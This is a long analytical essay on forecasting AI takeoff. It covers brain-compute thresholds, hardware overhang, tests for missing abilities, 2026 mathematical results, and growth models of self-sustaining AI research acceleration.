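The date when computers match the brain depends as much on the choice of computer as on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Computers reached Moravec's estimate of 10^14 in 2005 if one supercomputer is enough, and in 2026 if the machine has to cost $1,000. Moravec preferred the cheap machine because he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer just to imitate one person. He expected it in the 2020s, and on this trend he was right. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 by 2020, but it bought about a thousandth of that.

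AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses yet another standard, hardware that costs no more to run than a brain. It gives a 30 percent chance that such hardware already existed, 45 percent that it would arrive by 2040, and 25 percent that it would arrive later. If careful people can't tell whether hardware has passed a threshold, passing it probably didn't cause a jump in AI capability.

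### What followed the crossing

A chip that met the middle estimate of the brain's computing power went on sale in 2022, but no program on the market could make a single chip do everything a person can.

Part of the shortfall was in memory. Moravec had also estimated that the brain stores one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so matching that estimate would take 1,250 H100s.

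Training makes a much bigger difference. A brain-level chip might be able to run a human-level AI, but the AI has to be trained first. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. One H100 at full speed would need about three years to train GPT-3 and more than 600 years to train GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

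Ample hardware also doesn't help if nobody knows what to run on it. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If a brain of 100 billion neurons needs 10^15 operations a second, the worm's needs about three million at the same rate per neuron, which an ordinary computer could manage in the 1990s. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

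Brain-level hardware is therefore not enough for human-level AI, at least if brain level means 10^15 FLOP/s. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith's estimate, which assumed the right software.

AI did improve enormously after 2022. Genewein and colleagues list feats that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But the systems behind these feats had used vastly more computing than a single chip provides, and the trend in AI progress did not visibly change when a single chip reached 10^15. Alexander finds only two kinks in AI trends: the size of training runs began growing faster around 2010, and time horizons did so around 2024, when models started to spend more computing on each answer.

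The first kink falls close to the supercomputer dates in the table, but AI researchers were not using those supercomputers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two gaming graphics cards that together performed about 3 × 10^12 operations a second, well under 1 percent of Carlsmith's middle estimate.

Ajeya Cotra's later "Bio Anchors" report, published in 2020, tried to fix the argument by estimating the computing needed to train a human-level AI as well as to run one. It put the computing needed to run one at 10^16 operations a second, as *Biological Anchors* explains, and its training estimate led to a date in the 2050s. According to Alexander, the report was close on hardware prices and spending but assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200 percent. An updated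 version of the model that uses measured growth rates gives 2030.

Critics object to the whole method, not just to one wrong rate. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* points out that one of Cotra's guesses at the computing required was all the computing done by every animal during evolution, more than 90 percent of it by nematodes. Critics think a method that includes such a guess gives little reason to trust its others. Alexander replies that the extreme guesses canceled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one. His reply supports the average, but it doesn't show that the brain was the right thing to measure.

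Whichever of them is right, the error about algorithms shows a problem with any threshold stated in operations per second. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the computing needed for a given performance falls about 700-fold in six years. The threshold therefore falls as hardware improves, and the date when hardware reaches it depends on the rate of both changes.

### Where 2045 comes from

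Kurzweil doesn't place the singularity at the moment when computers match one brain, or even all of them. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind the date:

1. Ten billion people at 10^16 calculations a second each make 10^26 for all of humanity.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17, and the world will be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new hardware will therefore supply 10^26, as much as all human brains together.
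3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26, so a year's new hardware will supply a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil judged that matching humanity would not be a profound enough change to count as the singularity, but that a billionfold lead would be. AI Impacts objects that the argument gives no reason for the singularity to occur at that particular multiple. The choice of multiple changes the date: at the calculation's assumed pace of roughly tenfold growth every year and a half, a thousandfold lead would arrive around 2036 and a millionfold lead around 2041.

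The predicted pace is also doubtful. Kurzweil says elsewhere that information technology doubles in power about every year. At that rate, a billionfold increase would take 30 years instead of about 13. The book's shorter time depends on the growth rate itself rising. If a dollar keeps buying 1.5 times as much computing power each year, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second in about 2094.

Kurzweil also accepts Good's feedback argument, which describes a change in how growth works and could produce a real transition. But his date comes from the hardware calculation, which has no term for machines redesigning themselves.

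A number on a smooth curve can still mark a transition if something else changes near it. One way to check is to move the number tenfold in either direction and ask what would be different. Moravec's $1,000 machine does fairly well on this test because it represents a machine that costs less than the person it could replace, which gives employers a reason to switch. But wages and jobs vary so much that employers would probably switch in many small steps. Kurzweil's multiple does badly, since he gives no reason why a lead of a hundred million or ten billion times would have different effects from the one he chose. AI Impacts suggests a more modest use for it, which is to set a latest date by which something disruptive should have happened.

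### Hardware overhang

A stronger argument for a jump accepts that hardware is not enough. In the case Chalmers raised, hardware accumulates until the right algorithm arrives, and capability then jumps. This is known as a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. By contrast, if the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be costly and rare.

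*Taboo “compute overhang”* objects that people now use the term in several ways. It recommends a definition that is easier to measure, in which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

A large jump from an overhang requires four things:

1. There is a lot of hardware that the best AI systems are not using.
2. Developers can move it to a new system quickly.
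3. The missing algorithm arrives in one step, already much better than what came before.
4. No slightly worse algorithm is already doing most of the same work.

There is some reason to think that much better algorithms exist. *Computing overhang* observes that chess programs and IBM's *Jeopardy!*-playing Watson used up the capacity of large computers by searching deeper or scanning more data, and that this brute force is unlikely to be the best use of the machines.

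Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one can immediately run a great many copies, which adds to the worry. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its computing power. AI Impacts' objection that new software usually replaces something only slightly worse applies here too, so running many copies can make a jump bigger but can't cause one.

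AI Impacts also doubts that the hardware would be sitting unused, because developers would already have used more of it if that were a cheap way to get better results. Their behavior since then fits this argument. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips.

The history of algorithms is also evidence against a large jump. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. This pattern doesn't rule out a large jump. AI Impacts says it would find the single-algorithm argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps.

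However, a busy chip can still be available for another use. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, and OpenAI passed a million during 2025. Yet according to the figures quoted in *Contra Alexander's half-defence*, GPT-5, released that year, used only about 2.5 times as much training computing as GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 used somewhat more than five times as much. Most of OpenAI's chips were serving customers, running experiments or doing other work. OpenAI therefore had an overhang by the definition based on training runs, even though its chips were not idle.

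### How to measure an overhang today

The hardware side is easier to estimate. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). That is about 12 times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have made its largest training run about ten times bigger by reassigning its own chips, taking over every AI chip in the world would have allowed a run roughly 120 times bigger.

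Effective compute already grows about tenfold a year, so a roughly hundredfold increase amounts to about two years of progress. That increase is a generous upper limit, because reaching it would require every other AI company to hand over its chips.

The share of computing outside the leading companies is probably also shrinking, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled. Any such measurement quickly goes out of date. Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than OpenAI's fleet nine months earlier.

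The estimate of the brain's computing power matters again when calculating how many copies could run at once. If each copy needs 10^15 operations a second, 20 million H100s could run 20 million copies. At 10^13 they could run 2 billion, equal to about a quarter of the human population, and at 10^17 only 200,000.

An observer can avoid that uncertainty by comparing the amount of work that AI models and people can do, instead of estimating the brain's computing power. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number that a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. They estimated that OpenAI could deploy at least 7 million digital workers, though only for a narrow set of tasks. Even if OpenAI had devoted its whole end-of-2025 fleet to these workers, each would have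 had the computing power of about a quarter of an H100. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore looks more than sufficient for those tasks.

The software side is harder. One method is to run new programs on old machines, and hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* does this for chess. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. Ordinary PCs were therefore powerful enough for world-champion chess three years before Deep Blue won, but nobody knew how to write the software. hippke estimates that better chess algorithms gave about a hundredfold gain, equal to ten years of hardware progress.

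(The result also weakens a check that Moravec made. He took Deep Blue's speed as support for his estimate of the brain, but much of that speed was making up for its software.)

For current AI, the nearest equivalent is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and price competition, but much of it comes from getting more out of existing hardware. Developers are therefore using up any overhang gradually, which leaves less for a sudden discovery to exploit.

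None of these methods can measure how much better an undiscovered algorithm will be, so anyone who forecasts a jump from an overhang has to guess. In 1994 an observer could have counted every PC in the world without learning that they could play championship chess, because the program that would prove it did not exist. But such an algorithm would be easy to recognize once it arrived. If a model matched the current best with a thousandth of the training computing, that would be more than six years of algorithmic progress at once.

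## Testing whether a missing ability is a break point

Some forecasters think AI already has most of the ingredients of intelligence, and that its capability will leap once developers supply the last missing ability. They are predicting a level threshold in ability, not in computing power. The main evidence that such thresholds exist comes from human evolution.

### The argument from chimpanzees

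Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four steps:

1. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts. It contains no extra module for engineering.
2. Brains on the human line improved a little at a time, yet humans can go to the Moon and chimpanzees cannot.
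3. Small additions to the same machinery therefore produced an enormous change in results, so intelligence has at least one threshold.
4. If this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

Comparisons of brains mostly support the first step. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primates' brains and stands out for its total number of neurons. However, *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, as nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this difference as a slight upgrade, but nobody knows how large its effects were.

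Greater size alone has not made AI take off. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares cite these figures to show how quickly a model can grow threefold or fourfold, but AI had already gone through five or six increases of that size in the roughly four years between the two models.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "we're flying blind" about where the thresholds for AI lie. The decisive change in humans might have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture in which every part had to be good enough. No theory of intelligence identifies which, so they can't look at a current model and work out how close it is to a threshold. AI might need only another tripling in size, or a new design and a decade of research.

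Biologists can't yet fill this gap. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* says that explanations of how the human brain's unique features arose "have remained just that, hypotheses", because the necessary experiments on humans are nearly impossible. *Through Time and Across Traits* lists rival explanations of human evolution that include a richer diet, long-distance running, social scheming and accurate learning from others. A forecaster who favors accurate learning from others as the explanation would watch for something quite different in AI from one who favors brain size.

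The chimpanzee argument therefore gives some reason to believe in a threshold but, unlike Fermi's calculations for the uranium pile, no way to find it. The argument would have been just as strong in 2015 as in 2026, and a model's failure to take off can't count as evidence against it.

### Objections from evolution and culture

In a passage quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting for technology. Passing on knowledge helps a group far more than it helps the teacher, and natural selection acts mostly on individuals. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating technology, but there was little selection for such changes. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to make these improvements gradually. AI Impacts takes this argument to imply that selection for human-like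 success would probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities.

Ngo replies that culture may become useful abruptly, whatever evolution selects for. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the chain of learners has an average length of 1/(1 − p), counting the one who fails. The average is 10 learners at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so a modest gain in accuracy lets a group keep far more of what it discovers. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. Groups could become able to copy skills reliably one skill after another, so the total stock of culture could still grow smoothly.

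Ngo also doubts that developers are as thorough as Christiano assumes. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. An oversight like that could let a hardware overhang build up. And developers train models on what they can measure, so an ability nobody measures could lag for a long time, as culture did in chimpanzees.

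Ngo put a 50 percent chance on simple changes having been available to animals, and a 30 percent chance on developers continually pursuing every simple and powerful improvement. As Ngo reads it, Christiano's objection requires both. A commenter calculated from these numbers an 85 percent chance that Christiano is wrong, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly toward expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo answered that such a narrow argument leaves out most of what matters, which seems right. Another commenter defended Christiano with the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly. The physicist improves suddenly at algebra only because the earlier effort went into physics. The main question is whether developers' current tests already reward the ability that matters most.

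Another objection is that humans may owe their success to culture and language more than to individual intelligence. In an experiment described in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world and far better on social ones. A child of that age already has a much larger brain than a chimpanzee, so the extra size had not yet brought much advantage with physical problems. (Adults would of course have done better, but they have also had decades of teaching.)

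If culture explains the gap, AI may already have received the benefit, because it learns from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, language and science might not act as thresholds for AI. But they argue that AI could still lack something early humans had, such as long-term memory, and make an important jump once it gains the last missing ability. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from human evolution to AI training. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, warns against confidence on either side. Culture has shaped human genes for about ten thousand generations, so a trait that is unusual in modern humans may be a result of the jump in human ability rather than its cause.

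### Four candidates for the missing ability

Researchers can test whether a missing ability is a break point before AI acquires it by supplying the ability from outside. If they suspect that poor memory is holding an agent back, they can give it a complete record of its earlier work and see how much it improves. If it hardly improves, better built-in memory is unlikely to cause a sudden jump.

| Missing ability | How to measure it | What a jump would look like | What would count against it |
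|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory: keeping track of work over weeks | Run the same agent on a 20-session project with no notes, with its own notes, and with a complete record prepared by a person | With a new memory system, the agent succeeds as often in session 20 as in session 1 | The complete record barely helps |
| Continual learning: improving through work after training ends | Compare the agent's 1st, 10th and 100th jobs of an unfamiliar kind with a new employee's | The success rate goes from flat to rising for months | An agent that learns on the job does no better than one whose developer retrains it every few months |
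| Research judgment: choosing what is worth trying | Let AI and experienced researchers choose experiments for equal budgets, and have judges compare the results blind | Within one model generation, AI's choices go from worse than a beginner's to better than an expert's | Agents progress no faster when experts choose for them |
| Generality: applying skills outside the fields that training covered | Track scores in fields that developers have not targeted | Scores rise together in many unrelated fields | Each field improves only after developers spend heavily on it |

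These tests could miss a jump that requires several abilities at once. Suppose a project has four parts, each requiring a different ability, and an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing each part. It finishes the whole project about 6 percent of the time. Perfecting one ability raises that to only 12.5 percent, but perfecting the fourth after the other three raises it from 50 to 100 percent. Each ability doubles the success rate, yet the last one can seem responsible for the jump because it adds the most percentage points. Testers should therefore supply the abilities in combination as well as one at a time.

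Written reasoning is a useful precedent because AI models acquired it fairly recently. The first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024. After that, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training, according to Epoch AI. The new ability seems to have sped up progress over a series of models. A forecaster who expects the next ability to produce a single jump should explain why its effect would be different.

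The time horizon can also help show whether an ability is general. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect it to grow superexponentially, because an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks that take weeks should also manage tasks that take months. If they are right, the acceleration should appear outside programming as well. Acceleration in programming alone could mean that developers had concentrated on it.

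### Discovery rates before the autumn

If AI had gained a broadly useful ability, discoveries should have sped up in many fields. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, tested this with public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for changes in slope around January 2026, including discoveries that no one had credited to AI.

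The number of reported security flaws rose most sharply. People reported 9 flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, about eight times the 2025 rate. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, they reported 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, about eleven times the 2025 rate. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, but attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after it is found.

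Mathematics had probably sped up, but METR found that harder to establish. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, but that measures how much people wrote rather than how much they discovered. AI had also helped solve two problems from well-known lists and part of a third.

None of the seven series on algorithms had clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo rating points a year, and its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI's five contributions accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

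This unevenness is evidence against a general ability having arrived before August. It also undermines the popular explanation that AI improves suddenly wherever a computer can check the answer, since all seven algorithm series have clear numerical measures of success. METR suggests instead that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that some kinds of problem may be harder for AI, or that AI companies may be keeping better algorithms secret. The spending explanation is the easiest to test, because someone could spend a comparable amount on one of the flat series.

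### Did mathematics jump?

Two months later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well any fast program can approximate the answers to many hard problems. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent groups confirmed it within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest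 challenge* (2026).

To say whether this was a jump, we need a measure with a record. The October release contained a good one: the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Lower is better. METR had listed it in August among the series with no acceleration. The record stood at 2.371339, set in 2024, and OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25. The size of the jump depends on which earlier trend we extend:

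| Earlier trend | Average fall per year | Size of the jump, less the two years since the last record |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1990 | 0.021 | 4 years |
| 1969 to 2024 | 0.0079 | 13 years |
| 2010 to 2024 | 0.00017 | About 700 years |

Measured against the most recent trend, which a forecaster would have used, the result easily falls into AI Impacts' category of jumps worth more than a century of progress. Measured against the longer trend, it is still a jump of more than a decade. But Zvi notes that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so the computing time needed in practice has not made the same jump as the exponent.

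Counting solved problems gives a broader estimate. The October release settled 90 problems on one list of the 500 most important open problems. In the seven years to 2025, mathematicians resolved 13 of the 101 problems on a different list, by Ben Green. At that rate, resolving 90 out of 500 would take about ten years. This estimate is rough because the lists may differ in difficulty, but it also suggests that the release made many years of progress at once.

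Yes-or-no questions are harder to score. In August an OpenAI model proved that any arithmetic formula for the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers, needs at least about n^4/log n operations. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reported that in late November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no fixed power of n is enough. An improvement from roughly the fourth power to beyond every fixed power can't be expressed as a number of years.

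Some people instead check whether an ability arrived earlier than forecast, but an early arrival may only mean that forecasters misjudged a steady trend. The Riemann proof did beat forecasts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026.

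Partial progress was also a poor guide to how close a full proof was. In August, Claude raised the share of the relevant points proved to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, as described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A full proof arrived three months later, although it had been no closer after the August result than before, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

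### Whether a new ability caused it

AI made a jump in mathematics under the definition based on years of progress, but its mathematical skill had been rising in visible stages. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in a plane. An article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) called that a milestone but not a radical break. Like the 50-step task, a proof fails if any step is wrong, so steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden run of results.

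Earlier models could also have produced some of the results if someone had asked. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes ten results that took only about $2,000 worth of computing in August. After the announcement, people got two earlier models to solve at least one of the same problems in an ordinary chat. Zvi calls this a proofs overhang. Testers could measure it by giving older models the 4,000 October problems with the same prompt and budget, while blocking access to the published answers. The problems that only the newer model solved would show how much its ability had grown.

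The best candidate for a new ability is inventing mathematical theory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July that even AI's most impressive contributions had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step. The mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, but thought at first glance that Claude's full proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, another mathematician, said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory. Experts know that Claude's proof is correct, but not yet whether it required inventing new theory.

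Research judgment has been tested less. People chose the problems, and Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he directed the project toward a promising approach before Claude went beyond his understanding of some of the mathematics. A better test would let an AI decide which questions are worth asking and compare its choices with those of leading mathematicians.

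### Whether the jump spread

The jump did reach neighboring fields. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*, OpenAI announced on October 26 a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some computing problems must take. It also announced a proof that certain quantum field theories, which describe particles and forces, are mathematically sound. Both are theoretical results that an AI can reach without running an experiment.

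There is less evidence from the rest of science, and it is older. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on arXiv in June and found more of them, but no sign that each contained more results. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

A fair test of generality would use a field that depends on experiments and has a long numerical record, such as battery design, where progress can be measured in energy stored per kilogram. If AI-designed batteries reached a level of storage a decade ahead of the earlier trend, the same formula would count that as a jump. But building and testing batteries takes months or years, so the lack of such a result by early December is weak evidence about what the autumn's models can do.

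## Deriving the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

An AI that can prove theorems or write programs can also help build the next AI. If it helps enough, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more human researchers or computing hardware. We can derive the condition for this in a few lines of algebra, although nobody knows how to calculate when AI will gain an ability it lacks.

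The condition resembles the one for Fermi's uranium pile, where the chain reaction grew only if k, the average number of new neutrons produced per neutron, was above 1. Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons. If k is 0.99, about 366 remain after 100 generations and none after 1,000. If k is 1.01, there are about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000. This large difference in outcome comes from a 2 percent difference in k, but after five generations the two neutron counts would still be within about 10 percent of each other.

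To find the equivalent of k for AI, we compare how much research a better AI adds with how much harder the next improvement has become.

### From research effort to growth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it stands for algorithmic efficiency.
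- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labor.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.
- β (beta) is above zero and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers achieve 24 percent less percentage growth each time A doubles.

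Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which determines how long each doubling takes:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, then with a fixed number of human researchers the second takes 15.8 months and the third takes 20.9. To keep each doubling at 12 months, the workforce must grow by 59 percent every time A doubles. Jones's theory explains steady technological progress this way, with a growing population supplying more and more researchers.

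Now let AI do all the research. The labor available is

L = C × A

where C is the computing hardware devoted to research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research. So a doubling of A doubles the workforce, when 59 percent more would have been enough to keep the pace, and the next doubling comes sooner. With the values swapped, so that λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, keeping the pace would take 2.83 times as many researchers. The doubling of A still supplies only twice as many, so the next doubling comes later.

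Substituting C × A for L gives the general rule:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Progress therefore accelerates if the return ratio, r = λ/β, is above the feedback threshold of 1.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
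| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| First ten together, about a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |
| All doublings together | 93 months | No limit | No limit |

(The values of λ and β are illustrations, not estimates.)

In the accelerating case, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The formula would fail before then, for instance because each cycle of the loop takes some minimum time.

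The middle column applies only when λ and β are exactly equal. A loop run entirely by AI on fixed hardware would therefore almost never grow at a steady exponential rate. Its growth rate would rise or fall, but close to the threshold the change would be very hard to see. With λ = 0.51 and β = 0.50, the loop is past the threshold, but the tenth doubling still takes 11.3 months, and the full infinite series of doublings would take about 145 years.

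### What r means, and what it leaves out

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. This number equals λ/β when research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, because A then grows λ/β times as fast as the effort.

Input has to be measured cumulatively because technology builds on all earlier work. A company that doubled its research staff would not immediately have software twice as good. For output, Davidson and colleagues count an improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful for research as halving the cost of running the same AI. This definition covers gains in capability as well as efficiency.

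Davidson and colleagues use the human population as an example of a loop with r above 1. More people grew more food and also found better ways of farming, so each doubling came sooner than the last. The population took about 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million, and about 40 years to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Growth has since slowed, as the researchers expect it eventually will in every such loop.

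Published values of r aren't always comparable, because Ord uses the same letter for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A once AI does the research. In the accelerating example, r is 1.5 by the ratio and 1.2 by Ord's definition. Both exceed 1 in the same cases, so either shows whether progress accelerates, but their values aren't interchangeable.

Knowing r isn't enough to predict how fast progress will accelerate. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, r is still 1.5, but the whole series of doublings takes 64 months instead of 93. Two forecasters who agree on r and today's pace could still disagree by more than two years about when the formula breaks down.

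Progress can also speed up temporarily when r is below the threshold. Suppose that on the day AI takes over the research, it supplies ten times as much labor as the human researchers did. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, r is only 0.67, but the doubling time immediately falls from 12 months to 4.8. It then lengthens with each doubling and returns to 12 months once A has risen a hundredfold. That hundredfold gain takes about four years, instead of more than six and a half at the old pace. The initial drop in doubling time could be mistaken for self-sustaining acceleration, so an observer would have to wait and see whether the doublings kept getting shorter.

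### Linking different kinds of research

So far, C has been fixed. In practice AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops with different delays:

| What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|
| Software, such as training algorithms and data | About three months to train a leading model |
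| Chip technology, meaning the design of better chips | Many months to bring a design into factories and make enough chips |
| Chip production, with robots building and running factories | Years to build a factory |

The r values for these loops add together. Suppose software alone has an r of 0.7 and chip technology alone has 0.5. When cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles 0.7 times and computing power doubles 0.5 times. Research labor is the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times. Progress accelerates even though neither loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

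The delays still matter because, in this example, software research would gradually slow down until better chips arrived, limiting the acceleration to the pace of the chip industry. A takeoff within months would require r to be above 1 for software alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 percent chance of that, and about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

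*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to a network of research sectors, with a technological loop in which discoveries in one sector make research in another more productive. It also adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. The condition for a single kind of research is therefore too strict when other kinds also contribute.

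Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated. This result assumes that software research has already been fully automated, so it isn't a prediction of a singularity within six years from today. But it shows that a forecaster who looks only at software could miss the threshold, because small amounts of automation in other sectors might be enough to cross it.

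### Burtsev's reproduction number

The equation L = C × A assumes that everything an AI researcher produces goes straight into the next model. Real companies have to test the work, reject some of it and fit the rest into a training run. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows for these losses and for the delay before an improvement pays off. The result is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

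R = χ × a / σ

- a is the recursive gain. It measures how many percent faster research would go if AI became 1 percent better at it and nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi) is the operational closure, or the fraction of that gain that survives the development process and reaches the next AI system.
- σ (sigma) is the hardness of the research frontier. It measures how many percent harder further progress becomes when AI gets 1 percent better.

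Burtsev measures AI's research capability by how cheaply it completes a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. An extra improvement leads to larger and larger extra improvements over successive development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. The ratio r is the special case of R in which χ × a equals λ and σ equals β.

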